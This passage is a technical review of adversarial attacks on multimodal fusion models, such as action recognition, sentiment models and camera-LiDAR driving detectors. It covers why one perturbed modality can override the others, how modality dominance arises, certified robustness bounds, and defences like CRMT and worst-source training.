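A change too faint to notice can produce a margin this bad. In the earlier example of a weighted-sum classifier, moving each of 3,072 colour values by 0.03 changed a score by about 9. That turns a margin of +3 into about −6, just enough to cancel two clean margins of +3. Adding modalities makes the attack harder, but only in proportion to the total number. With five modalities at +3, the attacker has to shift one margin by 15, compared with 9 for three modalities.

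Ordinary training does little to prevent one perturbed modality from overturning the combined decision. On clean data the modalities mostly agree, and one modality rarely supports a wrong class by a large margin, so limiting each modality's margin would hardly lower the training loss. Concatenating the modalities' features doesn't limit the margins either. If the next layer computes weighted sums, each modality adds its own term to every class score, and one term can outweigh the rest.

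Limiting each vote protects the answer only if the clean votes are strong enough. If the two clean margins are +1 each and the attacked margin is limited to −3, the mean is −1/3 and the answer is still wrong. With only two modalities, even full-strength votes of +3 and −3 cancel out, so a system with one camera and one LiDAR cannot settle a disagreement by voting. It needs other evidence about which sensor to trust.

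### Three tasks with three modalities each

Yang and colleagues tested whether real models fail in this way, using three modalities so that the clean ones always outnumber the attacked one.

- **EPIC-Kitchens** has 39,596 video clips filmed from the viewpoint of a person in a kitchen. The model has to name the action as a verb and a noun, such as "cut" and "onion". Its inputs are video frames, optical flow (a map of how each part of the picture moves between frames) and sound.
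- **KITTI** is a driving dataset in which the model draws boxes around cars, pedestrians and cyclists. Its inputs are a camera image, a depth map from LiDAR and another depth map estimated from a pair of cameras.
- **CMU-MOSI** consists of 93 videos of film reviews, cut into short segments. The model has to decide whether the speaker's opinion is positive or negative, or place it on a seven-step scale, from the text, the sound and the video.

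In each model, separate networks extract features from the three modalities, and later layers combine them. The attack was ten-step PGD, with a budget of 8/256 for the frames and optical flow in EPIC-Kitchens and for the video in CMU-MOSI, and 16/256 for all three KITTI inputs. Sound had a budget of 0.8 in both datasets that include it, on a scale not comparable with pixel values. For text, the attacker could replace one word per sentence.

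The table gives results for concatenation fusion. Car detection is measured by average precision, a score out of 100 that reflects both how many cars the model finds and how many of its detections are correct. The last column gives the score of a separate model trained without the attacked modality.

| Task | Attacked modality | No attack | Under attack | Model trained on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
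| Action | Video frames | 30.2% | 0.0% | 21.9% |
| Action | Optical flow | 30.2% | 0.0% | 23.8% |
| Action | Sound | 30.2% | 0.0% | 25.6% |
| Cars | Camera image | 93.5 | 14.3 | 90.4 |
| Cars | LiDAR depth | 93.5 | 1.58 | 93.2 |
| Cars | Stereo depth | 93.5 | 3.57 | 92.8 |
| Opinion, two classes | Sound | 79.82% | 56.92% | 78.64% |
| Opinion, two classes | Video | 79.82% | 51.23% | 73.36% |
| Opinion, two classes | Text | 79.82% | 39.50% | 69.82% |

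The last column shows that a model finds cars almost as well without the LiDAR depth map as with it, so the two clean modalities contain enough information for the task. But when an attacker corrupts the depth map, average precision falls to 1.58. The corrupted input therefore overrides correct information that the model still receives.

The scores for opinions look less dramatic mainly because there are only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. Replacing one word per sentence lowers accuracy to well below 50%. On the seven-step scale, the same kind of attack lowers accuracy from 49.69% to 9.97%, which is below the roughly 14% that guessing would give.

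Ten-step PGD is a fairly weak attack by current standards, but this matters little here because several of the scores are already zero.

The tests are also less realistic because Yang and colleagues altered the input files directly, changing one input and leaving the others intact. Optical flow is computed from video frames and the stereo depth map from camera images, so someone who altered the scene in front of the cameras would probably change several inputs at once. Altering the files is a clean way to test the fusion, but it does not show that an attacker could change only one input to a car's system.

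#### Averaging the outputs

Yang and colleagues also tested mean fusion, a form of late fusion that averages the separate models' class scores, as in the three-vote example. It fails in the same way. Action accuracy falls from 27.6% to 0.0% whichever modality is attacked, and average precision for cars falls from 93.6 to between 3.08 and 12.6.

The verb results support the voting explanation. Under attack, mean fusion ranks the correct verb first in at most 0.4% of clips but still places it in the top five in 48% to 64%, compared with 86% without an attack. The attacked modality seems to push a wrong verb to the top, while the votes from the clean modalities keep the correct one close behind. With concatenation, the attack pushes the correct verb further down the ranking, leaving it in the top five in only 21% to 25% of clips.

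Averaging probabilities instead of raw scores would limit each modality's influence, because a probability must lie between 0 and 1. For two classes, a margin of +3 gives the correct class a probability of about 95%, and a margin of −12 gives it almost zero. With two clean modalities at +3 and an attacked one at −12, the average is about 64%, so the combined answer stays correct. But this would help less in a hard task with many classes. If both clean modalities give the correct action 40% and the attacked one gives a wrong action 100%, the correct action averages 27% and the wrong one at least 33%.

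### Attacks without knowledge of the fusion

The attack is defined for an attacker who knows the whole model and all its inputs, including the unperturbed ones. Yang and colleagues found that an attacker can succeed with much less knowledge. They trained a classifier on a single modality, built the perturbation against it, and gave the full model the perturbed input together with the two clean ones. Action accuracy fell to between 0.1% and 0.4% with concatenation, almost as low as in the direct attack, and to between 0.1% and 0.5% with mean fusion.

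An attacker can therefore ignore how the model combines its inputs and what the other sensors record. However, the attacker still needs to know the feature extractor, because the single-modality classifier used the same one as the full model. Attackers may sometimes know it, since developers often reuse public networks as extractors, but the experiment does not show that attacks transfer between models with different extractors.

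Both the extractors and the layers that combine their features are weak points. When Yang and colleagues perturbed one modality's extracted features directly, action accuracy again fell to 0.0% with both kinds of fusion. A more robust image network would make harmful features harder to produce, but the combining layers would remain just as vulnerable to them.

### Early and late fusion

The damage also depends on when the model combines its inputs. Yang and colleagues compared early and late fusion on UCF-101, a dataset of short action videos, by treating several frames of one video as separate inputs and attacking only one frame. The early-fusion model joined the frames into one large picture before processing them, and the late-fusion model processed each frame separately and averaged the outputs.

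| Frames | Early, no attack | Early, one frame attacked | Late, no attack | Late, one frame attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 69.7% | 16.3% | 72.4% | 46.9% |
| 3 | 70.2% | 20.8% | 73.0% | 62.0% |
| 4 | 68.3% | 20.0% | 74.0% | 66.7% |
| 5 | 70.9% | 22.5% | 73.5% | 67.0% |

Late fusion benefits from extra frames, as the voting calculation predicts. With five frames it loses only 6.5 points. Early fusion loses about 50 points regardless of the number of frames. Yang and colleagues suggest that in early fusion the attacked input affects how the network extracts features from the clean inputs, while late fusion mostly prevents this.

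Late fusion was also more accurate than early fusion under attack on CMU-MOSI. When the audio was attacked, an early-fusion transformer had a two-class accuracy of 15.9%, compared with 56.92% for late fusion. The gap was smaller under a text attack, with 27.5% for early fusion and about 39% for late fusion.

It is unclear why averaging helps so much on UCF-101 and so little on EPIC-Kitchens and KITTI, where mean fusion also combines separate outputs. Frames from one video resemble each other far more than a picture resembles a sound, so their predictions may agree more strongly. The datasets and networks also differ. Late fusion seems safer, but it does not make a model robust by itself.

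### Sound and picture

When one of only two modalities is perturbed, the clean one no longer has a majority. In *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?*, Tian and Xu (2021) trained models to recognise events from a video frame and its sound. They used MIT-MUSIC, which has solo performances on 11 instruments, and Kinetics-Sounds, which has 27 kinds of human activity, such as tap dancing and chopping wood. The table compares the models' accuracy under the strongest attack tested, a version of PGD with momentum, with that of models that use only one clean modality.

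| Model and input | MIT-MUSIC | Kinetics-Sounds |
|---|---|---|
| Both modalities, no attack | 88.46% | 72.42% |
| Both, sound attacked | 6.73% | 3.87% |
| Both, picture attacked | 1.92% | 1.55% |
| Picture only, no attack | 81.73% | 66.08% |
| Sound only, no attack | 59.62% | 35.99% |

On clean data, adding sound to the picture raises accuracy by 6 to 7 points. It also lets an attacker ruin the model's accuracy by changing only the sound, which would not affect a picture-only model. According to Tian and Xu, the combined model is still more accurate when the perturbation is very small, but falls below the single-modality model once the perturbation is large enough.

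Perturbing one modality can also change how a network interprets the other. Tian and Xu trained a network to mark the part of a picture that a sound comes from. In their examples, altering only the sound made the network mark the wrong place in the unchanged picture.

Their comparison of five fusion methods is weaker evidence for the voting explanation. Under one-step FGSM attacks on both modalities, models that kept the two sets of features side by side were 13% to 15% accurate on MIT-MUSIC, compared with 4% to 5% for models that mixed them before the final layer. Two of the methods used learned gates, which can reduce a modality's weight, but the gates brought no clear benefit, probably because they were trained without attacked inputs. The test set has only 104 videos, so differences of a few points mean little, and a stronger attack might bring the accuracy of all five methods close to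 zero.

### Camera patches against camera-LiDAR detectors

Manufacturers of self-driving cars combine cameras with LiDAR partly because each sensor can compensate for the other's failures. Several researchers have also recommended fusion as a defence against attacks. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Fusion is Not Enough*, tested this on six 3D object detectors. They added a printed-looking patch to the camera images and left the LiDAR data unchanged. Unlike the 8/255 budget, which limits how much each pixel can change, a patch can take any colours but covers only a small area.

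Models that use only LiDAR are considerably more accurate at this task than models that use only cameras, so the camera is the less important sensor, but attacks on it still worked. When Cheng and colleagues placed the patch on a target object, the fusion detectors' average confidence in that object fell from 0.728 to 0.156. For BEVFormer, which has no LiDAR, it fell from 0.955 to 0.095. Correct LiDAR data thus reduced the relative loss only from 90% to 79%, much less protection than one would expect from the more informative sensor. The detection of other objects hardly changed.

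Patches on the road, away from any object, lowered the mean average precision of BEVFusion-PKU from 0.824 to 0.353 and that of BEVFusion-MIT from 0.886 to 0.553. Pedestrian detection was among the worst affected, with average precision falling from 0.99 to 0.24 and 0.34 respectively. The other four fusion models lost at most about 1%. Both affected models convert the camera images into a top-down map and combine it with a similar map from the LiDAR, which may let a patch in one place disturb a wide area. A designer can therefore prevent some attacks by choosing a different form of fusion, although no model in the test withstood a patch on the object itself.

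Cheng and colleagues also photographed a real scene with three pedestrians on a closed road. The average detection score was 0.672 without the attack and 0.217 with it. This shows that the patch still works after being printed and photographed. However, the camera stood on a tripod and the LiDAR data came from a matching scene in the original dataset, so the experiment did not test a moving car with both sensors running.

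The concern persists with newer detectors. In *AdvMTO*, Cui, Tan and colleagues (2026) note that fusion does not ensure robustness, although their attack changes the camera and LiDAR data together.

### Why some modalities do more damage

The camera results show that a modality can be dangerous without being the most useful one. A first-order calculation helps explain this. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, attack the features of each modality and set the budget to a fixed fraction λ of the size of those features. Write $z_i$ for the features of modality $i$. For a small attack in the direction of the gradient, the loss rises by approximately

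$$\lambda\,\|z_i\|\,\|\nabla_{z_i}L\|.$$

Suppose the picture features have size 10 and a gradient of size 0.2, while the sound features have size 4 and a gradient of size 1. With λ = 0.1, an attack on the picture raises the loss by about 0.2 and an attack on the sound by about 0.4. The product of feature size and gradient size does not depend on the scale of the features. If the sound features doubled and the weights that follow them halved, the gradient would halve and the product would stay the same.

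Neither factor measures how much a modality contributes to accuracy on clean data. Zhang and colleagues attacked one modality at a time with the same λ and found clear differences. Video was the most vulnerable on CMU-MOSEI, a larger relative of CMU-MOSI. In Yang and colleagues' tests on CMU-MOSI, the text attack did the most harm. These results do not necessarily conflict, because one attack changed features and the other changed words. Any ranking of modalities by vulnerability also depends on how the tester sets the attack budgets.

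### Noise and missing modalities

A combined model may cope well with a broken sensor and still fail under attack, because an attack makes a modality count toward a wrong answer rather than just removing its support for the right one. In the three-vote example, a missing modality might contribute a margin of 0, which leaves a mean of +2. Random noise has even less effect. Random changes mostly cancelled out in the weighted-sum classifier, so the noisy modality would still contribute about +2.9.

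The figures for missing modalities in Yang and colleagues' table fit this account. Removing one modality lowers action accuracy by 5 to 8 points and average precision for cars by at most about 3 points. However, these models were trained without the missing modality, so the figures show how much information the other modalities contain, not how a finished model reacts to a broken sensor. A model trained on all three might do considerably worse if one of them suddenly went blank, because it has not learnt to handle a blank input.

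Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, come closer to that situation by disturbing one sensor of a finished model. They tested two object detectors and three models that estimate distances. Under the strongest Gaussian blur of the camera image, both detectors lost about a quarter of their mean average precision, and one distance model's average error rose to about five times its normal size. Removing 70% of the radar points had little effect, lowering mean average precision from 0.380 to 0.370 for one detector and from 0.575 to 0.559 for the other.

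Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' heavy dependence on the camera, and to how the models filter radar points and give doubtful ones less weight. They call the disturbances attacks, but did not optimise any of them against the models. The camera results show that even a crude disturbance can do serious harm. The radar results are weaker evidence of robustness, because an attacker who knew the filtering rules could place false points where the model would accept them. Adding half as many ghost points as there were original points lowered the second detector's score only from 0.575 to 0.537, but Zhou and colleagues did not search for the most harmful positions.

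## When one modality dominates the decision

The camera-radar models that Zhou and colleagues tested depended heavily on the camera, and disturbing it did far more harm than disturbing the radar. In stronger cases, known as modality dominance, a model relies on one modality so much that the others hardly affect its decision. For example, some networks that answer questions about images learn to ignore the image and guess from the wording of the question, as Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) note in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning*.

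### Why joint training favours one modality

In joint training, one loss on the combined output trains the networks for all modalities. Suppose a model chooses between two classes by adding the margins from sound and picture. At the start both margins are 0, the correct class gets a probability of 50%, and the cross-entropy falls at a rate of 0.5 per unit of extra margin. If the sound network learns faster and reaches a margin of 4, the correct class gets 98%, and the loss falls at a rate of only 0.018 per unit. The gradient reaching the picture network is then 28 times smaller, although that network has learnt nothing yet. According to *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation* (2022), the better-performing modality usually dominates training in this way and leaves the others undertrained.

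Huang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Modality Competition*, prove that one modality comes to dominate in a simple late-fusion network. Each modality has one layer of smoothed ReLUs, and the network adds up their outputs. Every class has a characteristic feature in each modality, and the network learns a feature faster the more strongly it already represents it. If the growth rate is proportional to the square of the current strength, a feature that starts at 0.010 has reached only 0.057 by the time one that starts at 0.012 reaches 1. The loss then falls, and the weaker feature stays near its initial level for the rest of training.

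Which modality a jointly trained network relies on for a class depends on the strength of each modality's signal and on the random initial weights, so there is a small chance that it relies on a much weaker one. Joint training can therefore produce a higher error rate than training on one modality alone. Suppose the picture is uninformative for 2% of examples and the sound for 10%. A network trained only on pictures has an error rate of about 2%. If a jointly trained network relies on pictures for 70% of the classes and on sound for the rest, its error rate is about 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10%, or 4.4%.

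Huang and colleagues also trained networks to classify products from an image and a text. For some classes, such as "fabric", a network trained only on images had some accuracy, but the image encoder from joint training had none. Dominance can therefore differ from class to class, and an average over the whole dataset may hide these differences. The theorem is harder to apply to standard networks, because the runaway growth comes from the smoothed ReLU, which rises as the cube or a higher power near zero. It also assumes training from random weights, and Huang and colleagues suggest that pre-trained encoders avoid some of the problem.

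Wu and colleagues propose a similar explanation, the greedy learner hypothesis, in which a network comes to rely on whichever modality it learns from fastest. They tested it on networks with a branch for each modality and connections between the branches at several depths. On average, the networks favoured one input when the two were different modalities, but not when both were copies of the same modality. This fits the hypothesis, since a network should learn equally fast from identical inputs.

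The clearest example uses pairs of digit pictures, one coloured and one grey. The colour nearly determines the digit in the training data, but not in the test data. A network trained only on the grey pictures was 99.1% accurate, while one trained on both was 45.3% accurate. The joint network had learnt the easy colour cue and largely neglected the shapes.

To keep one modality from dominating, Wu and colleagues compare how fast the network's parameters change for each modality. When the difference grows too large, they take a few training steps that make the network learn from the slower one. This raised accuracy on the digits to 91.0%. The gains were smaller on views of 3D objects, from 90.1% to 91.4%, and on hand gestures, from 79.8% to 80.2%. The hand gesture gain is well within the variation between runs.

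### Measuring dominance

The simplest measure of how much a trained model relies on one modality is the accuracy it loses when that modality is missing. The tester can replace the modality with zeros or its average value, or shuffle it so that each picture is paired with another example's sound. Shuffling keeps the input realistic but is a harsher test, because the shuffled sound may support a wrong class, whereas a blank one mostly removes support for the right class.

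Wu and colleagues' conditional utilisation rate applies this idea inside the network. For a model that recognises hand gestures from colour video and depth, they take the output of the colour branch and measure its accuracy $A$ with information from the depth branch, and its accuracy $A'$ without it. The rate for depth, given colour, is

$$u(\text{depth}\mid\text{colour})=\frac{A-A'}{A}.$$

In one of Wu and colleagues' models, the colour branch lost 63% of its accuracy without information from the depth branch, while the depth branch lost 1% without information from colour. They conclude that the model ignores colour almost completely, which is slightly too strong, because the colour branch kept 37% of its accuracy on its own.

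Another option is to compare gradients. For each modality, Zhang and colleagues multiply feature size by gradient size, then divide the product by the total for all modalities. In the earlier example, this gives shares of 33% for the picture and 67% for the sound. These shares describe the effect of small changes, which can differ greatly from the effect of removing a modality.

*Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* (2026) instead trains a linear classifier, or probe, on each encoder's features without letting the probe affect the encoder. The gap between the probes' accuracies measures how unevenly the encoders have learnt, but not whether the combined model uses what they have learnt.

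### Information, reliance and fragility

Information, reliance and fragility are different properties. A modality's information is what it can contribute to the task. The accuracy of a separate model trained on that modality alone gives a rough estimate of it. Reliance is how much a particular model's decision depends on the modality, which can be measured by removing or shuffling the modality. Fragility is how far a small change to the modality can move the evidence the model extracts from it.

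Results on Kinetics-Sounds show that a network can rely more on the less informative modality. Tian and Xu's picture-only model was nearly twice as accurate on this dataset as their sound-only model. In *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), a different group from the one that ran the EPIC-Kitchens and KITTI tests, trained a joint network on a slightly larger version of the dataset. Their network was 64.3% accurate with both modalities, 48.0% without the picture and 23.0% without the sound. It therefore relied more on the sound, although the picture was more informative in Tian and Xu's tests. The two groups used different networks, so part of the difference may reflect how well each one learnt from pictures.

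A network's reliance on a modality also differs from its vulnerability to attacks on that modality. With an ℓ2 budget of 1, attacking the sound lowered the joint network's accuracy to 11.0%, while attacking the picture lowered it only to 61.6%. Attacking the picture did much less harm than removing it. But using the same budget for both attacks exaggerates the contrast. If the frames have the usual 224 by 224 pixels and values from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 change of 1 spread evenly over a single frame moves each value by less than 0.7/255, so the picture attack was very weak.

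On Food101, which pairs photographs of food with text, the order was reversed. Removing the image lowered accuracy from 82.2% to 78.3%, but a PGD attack on it lowered accuracy to 72.8%. Attacking a modality that a model barely needs can therefore reduce accuracy more than twice as much as removing it.

### A bound on the change a model withstands

Yang and colleagues combine reliance and fragility in a lower bound on the smallest change that can alter a model's decision. Their model has a separate encoder for each modality, and a linear layer turns the joined features into class scores. For a correct class and one wrong class, three quantities describe modality $m$:

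- The margin $\zeta_m$ is the distance of its features from the boundary between the two classes, measured within that modality.
- The weight $c_m$ is how much a unit of margin counts in the combined decision.
- The steepness $\tau_m$ is the fastest rate at which a change to the input can change the margin.

The correct class leads by $c_1\zeta_1+c_2\zeta_2+\beta$, where β is a constant that does not depend on the input. A change of length $r_m$ to modality $m$ reduces this lead by at most $c_m\tau_m r_m$. To change the decision, the attacker has to remove the whole lead. The total ℓ2 length of the attack must therefore be at least

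$$\frac{c_1\zeta_1+c_2\zeta_2+\beta}{\sqrt{(c_1\tau_1)^2+(c_2\tau_2)^2}}.$$

If the attacker can change only modality 1, the denominator is $c_1\tau_1$. A complete guarantee is the smallest value over all wrong classes.

The product $c_m\tau_m$ measures how vulnerable the decision is to changes in modality $m$. Dominance affects the bound by giving the preferred modality a large weight, which magnifies any change to its margin, and by leaving the other modalities undertrained, with small margins that add little to the lead. If the preferred modality's margin also changes steeply with its input, its product is much larger than the other and almost entirely determines the denominator. An attacker who can change both modalities then gains little over one who can change only the preferred one.

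The preferred modality need not be fragile, though. The table applies the bound to two examples, with β = 0 and margins of 2 and 1. The steepness values are 2 and 1 in the fragile case, and 0.5 and 4 in the sturdy case. The last three columns give the smallest attack that could succeed according to the bound.

| Dominant modality | Weights | Attack on modality 1 | Attack on modality 2 | Attack on both |
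|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fragile | 3 and 1 | 1.17 | 7.00 | 1.15 |
| Fragile | 2 and 2 | 1.50 | 3.00 | 1.34 |
| Fragile | 1 and 2 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.41 |
| Sturdy | 3 and 1 | 4.67 | 1.75 | 1.64 |
| Sturdy | 2 and 2 | 6.00 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Sturdy | 8 and 1 | 4.25 | 4.25 | 3.01 |

Equal weights help when the dominant modality is fragile, but when it is sturdy they reduce the guarantee against the worst attack by more than half. In both cases, protection against an attacker who can choose either modality is best when the two products $c_m\tau_m$ are equal. Until they are, giving more weight to the modality with the smaller product increases the lead without increasing the larger product. When the dominant modality is sturdy, equal products require a weight ratio of 8 to 1, so the most robust model is even more dominated by one modality than the original.

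Larger margins also help only if the steepness does not grow with them. If training simply triples the size of a modality's features, its margin and steepness both triple. Tripling the second modality's features in the sturdy case, with weights of 3 and 1, would lower the guarantee against a joint attack from 1.64 to 0.74. *Multimodal Negative Learning* (2025) derives a similar bound for late fusion and concludes that larger margins in the individual modalities increase robustness, a conclusion that needs the same qualification.

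*SAGG* (2026) gives a simpler guarantee for one perturbed modality: half the lead divided by the fastest rate at which that modality can change any class score. The paper halves the lead because the correct score may fall while a wrong one rises. Yang and colleagues bound the difference between the scores directly, so their guarantee is at least as large. It can be much larger if a change to the modality moves both scores in nearly the same way, because the difference then hardly changes.

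Both bounds assume that each encoder handles only its own modality. When the encoders exchange information, changing the sound can also change the picture's margin. Yang and colleagues add a term to the denominator for each such effect.

### Training to raise the bound

In an ordinary classifier, the same weights determine both $\zeta_m$ and $c_m$, so changing one also changes the other. Yang and colleagues' two-step training method, Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training (CRMT), separates them. Within each modality, it fixes the length of each class's weight vector and keeps the vectors orthogonal. A separate number for each class and modality then sets how much that modality counts for that class.

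In the first step, the program trains the whole network with cross-entropy plus a term that favours the modality with the weakest evidence. Write $s_{m,k}$ for modality $m$'s own score for class $k$, and $y$ for the correct class. For one example, the term is

$$\log\sum_m\frac{\sum_{k\ne y}e^{s_{m,k}}}{e^{s_{m,y}}}.$$

In the earlier two-class example, the sound has a margin of 4 and the picture a margin of 0, so their fractions are 0.018 and 1. The term falls by 0.98 per unit of extra picture margin, whereas the cross-entropy falls by only 0.018. The picture network therefore keeps learning even after the sound is enough to classify the example correctly. However, the term does not penalise steepness.

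In the second step, the program freezes the encoders and adjusts only the modality weights to raise the average bound. This step does take steepness into account.

Yang and colleagues tested CRMT on three video datasets. Kinetics-Sounds has 31 action classes and VGGSound has 309 sound-event classes, and both provide audio and images. UCF101 has 101 action classes, and its inputs are video frames and optical flow. The table shows accuracy without an attack and under a PGD attack on both modalities with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

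The comparison includes three balancing methods. Gradient Blending gives each modality its own loss and adjusts its weight according to how fast that modality learns and overfits. OGM, from *Balanced Multimodal Learning via On-the-fly Gradient Modulation*, shrinks the gradient of the modality that contributes more. PMR (prototypical modal rebalance) is a 2023 method by Fan and colleagues.

| Training | Kinetics-Sounds clean | Attacked | UCF101 clean | Attacked | VGGSound clean | Attacked |
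|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 64.3% | 26.8% | 74.2% | 43.1% | 49.6% | 5.6% |
| Gradient Blending | 70.4% | 34.4% | 78.4% | 20.5% | 52.9% | 17.4% |
| OGM | 65.1% | 27.0% | 74.3% | 37.7% | 49.8% | 6.9% |
| PMR | 68.9% | 33.1% | 74.2% | 29.2% | 50.3% | 5.9% |
| Adversarial | 65.6% | 50.7% | 72.8% | 59.8% | 50.9% | 40.9% |
| CRMT | 75.8% | 46.8% | 78.9% | 43.3% | 52.6% | 12.4% |
| CRMT, adversarial | 76.2% | 60.2% | 75.9% | 60.2% | 53.8% | 41.4% |

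CRMT raises accuracy under attack by 20 points on Kinetics-Sounds, but by only 0.2 on UCF101 and 6.8 on VGGSound. Adversarial training does better on all three datasets. Adding CRMT to adversarial training raises accuracy by another 9.5 points on Kinetics-Sounds. The gains on the other two are half a point or less and could be due to chance.

Most of that 9.5-point gain comes from better accuracy in general. The adversarially trained network keeps 77% of its clean accuracy under attack, and the one with CRMT keeps 79%. CRMT is a clear improvement on this dataset because it raises accuracy both with and without the attack, but it adds little resistance to the attack itself.

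The gain also depends on how the modalities interact. On Kinetics-Sounds, CRMT raised accuracy under PGD from 28.6% to 47.5% with larger encoders and from 8.7% to 20.8% with a pre-trained transformer. Accuracy rose only from 32.1% to 33.6% with a network that exchanges information between the encoders at intermediate layers. We would expect a smaller gain there because the analysis behind CRMT assumes independent encoders. Yang and colleagues ran all these attacks themselves, and an adaptive attack might lower the figures.

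### Whether balancing the modalities helps

The next table shows how balancing changes accuracy on Kinetics-Sounds when one modality is missing or is attacked using PGD with an ℓ2 budget of 1.

| Training | Picture missing | Sound missing | Picture attacked | Sound attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 48.0% | 23.0% | 61.6% | 11.0% |
| Gradient Blending | 48.3% | 43.0% | 65.6% | 15.7% |
| OGM | 46.3% | 20.7% | 62.4% | 11.6% |
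| PMR | 48.4% | 31.5% | 64.9% | 15.2% |
| Adversarial | 48.2% | 26.2% | 63.2% | 36.9% |
| CRMT | 56.0% | 59.1% | 68.2% | 32.7% |
| CRMT, adversarial | 54.7% | 62.6% | 69.8% | 46.4% |

With CRMT, the network relies about equally on the two modalities, since its accuracy is similar whichever one is removed. Yet its accuracy is only 32.7% when the sound is attacked, less than half its accuracy when the pictures are attacked. Adversarial training hardly changes the network's reliance on sound but more than triples its accuracy under the sound attack. Balanced reliance is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a large gain in robustness, although combining the two methods works best.

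Robustness also depends on how a method tries to balance the modalities. OGM slows the learning of the dominant modality, and on this dataset it improves neither balance nor robustness much. Gradient Blending and CRMT train each modality to classify on its own as well as jointly, and they improve both. *On-the-fly Modulation for Balanced Multimodal Learning* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2024) adds a method that randomly drops the dominant modality's features during training. This prepares a network for missing features, but not for features that support a wrong class.

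The UCF101 results show that balancing modalities can come with a large loss of robustness. Gradient Blending raised clean accuracy by about 4 points but cut accuracy under attack from 43.1% to 20.5%. OGM and PMR also lowered accuracy under attack. Yang and colleagues credit Gradient Blending with larger margins, but larger margins do not explain the drop.

This may be because the balancing methods shifted weight from a sturdy modality to a fragile one, as in the sturdy case above. Testing this would require attacking the frames and the optical flow separately, but the published comparison on UCF101 covers only attacks on both. Balancing may also not be the cause, since two other methods in the comparison, which aim at robustness directly, also lowered accuracy under attack, to 24.3% and 19.2%.

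Food101 is closer to a test with a known dominant modality, because the network's accuracy falls to 5.0% without the text. CRMT barely reduced this dependence. It raised accuracy without the text to only 7.6%, and accuracy under an image attack from 72.8% to 73.1%. Yang and colleagues did not attack the text, because gradient attacks do not apply directly to words, so it is unclear whether the network would withstand text attacks. The earlier results on CMU-MOSI, where replacing one word per sentence badly hurt performance, suggest that it may not.

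Recent work on balancing modalities mostly pursues goals other than adversarial robustness. *Probe-Guided Gradient Balancing for Multimodal Learning* argues that existing methods mostly hold back the strong modality, and instead uses probes to decide when to strengthen the weaker encoder's gradients. It mainly reports improved or competitive performance on eight benchmarks, rather than accuracy under attack. *Contribution-Guided Asymmetric Learning for Robust Multimodal Fusion under Imbalance and Noise* (2025) reports that strengthening the gradients of the modality that already contributes more improved results on AVE, a dataset of audio-visual events, which suggests that treating modalities equally is not always best even without an attacker.

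Among studies that measure accuracy under attack, *Rethinking Audio-Visual Adversarial Vulnerability from Temporal and Modality Perspectives* (2025) reports large gains on Kinetics-Sounds, but from a form of adversarial training rather than from rebalancing. Zhang and colleagues come closest to testing balance, with a training method that reduces the model's sensitivity to every modality and has the most effect on the most vulnerable ones. The method evens out vulnerability rather than reliance. The bound also favors evening out vulnerability when an attacker may choose either modality.

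## Defences for a single perturbed modality

Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, had already proposed training that evens out a model's sensitivity to its inputs. They started from a linear model with two sources, such as a camera and a LiDAR. The camera provides its own information $z_1$, the LiDAR provides $z_2$, and both provide the shared information $z_3$. The correct output is

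$$y=\beta_1z_1+\beta_2z_2+\beta_3z_3.$$

The model can take the shared part, $z_3$, from either source. If it weights the camera's copy by $g_1$ and the LiDAR's copy by $g_2$, its output is correct on clean data whenever $g_1+g_2=\beta_3$, so clean data provide no basis for choosing one split over another. But the split determines how much an error in one source changes the output.

Suppose the three β weights are 1, 2 and 3. The noise columns of the table give the mean squared error when every component of one source has independent noise with variance 1. The attack columns give the largest change in the output when the attacker may move every component by up to 1.

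| $g_1$ and $g_2$ | Noise, camera | Noise, LiDAR | Attack, camera | Attack, LiDAR | Attack, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 3 | 1 | 13 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1.5 and 1.5 | 3.25 | 6.25 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| 2 and 1 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Ordinary least squares splits the shared information evenly between the camera and the LiDAR, which is also the best split against noise in both sources at once. Against noise in only one source, the best split takes more of the shared information from the camera, because the model already depends more on the LiDAR for $z_2$.

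Kim and Ghosh conclude that, for attacks, training against a joint attack can do just as well as training against single-source attacks, as long as neither source's own information is too important. But joint training doesn't guarantee this result, because all three splits in the table lose the same amount under the joint attack, so it does not favour the last split over the first.

### Training on the worst source

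Kim and Ghosh therefore train on the loss from whichever single source does the most damage:

$$\max_i\,L\big(f_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_i+u_i,\dots,x_m),\,y\big),$$

where $u_i$ is noise added to source $i$. Their training program alternates between clean and noisy batches. For a noisy batch, it adds noise to one source at a time, computes the loss for each, and updates the network using the largest. A cheaper version skips the comparison and takes the sources in turn.

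They also designed the latent ensemble layer, a fusion layer that learns which camera and LiDAR features to combine. Averaging always combines features by position, the first camera feature with the first LiDAR feature and so on, even if they describe different things. A penalty on the new layer's weights keeps each combination small, so some features can pass through without mixing with the other source.

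The table gives their results for AVOD, a camera-LiDAR detector, on KITTI cars of moderate difficulty. "Noisy" is the lower of the two average precision scores when one source has strong Gaussian noise.

| Training | Averaging, clean | Averaging, noisy | New layer, clean | New layer, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 72.74 | 41.84 | 67.69 | 53.95 |
| Noise in both sources | 66.68 | 52.72 | 64.75 | 58.25 |
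| Worst source | 67.10 | 62.14 | 65.00 | 60.39 |
| Sources in turn | 67.61 | 57.61 | 66.42 | 55.48 |

With averaging, training on the worst source raises the noisy score by 20 points and cuts the gap between the two sources from 22 points to 3. The new layer helps an ordinarily trained detector but not one trained on the worst source. Kim and Ghosh's claim that their methods preserve performance on clean data holds for easy and hard cars, but at moderate difficulty worst-source training with averaging lowers the score by 5.6 points, and the new layer alone lowers it by 5.

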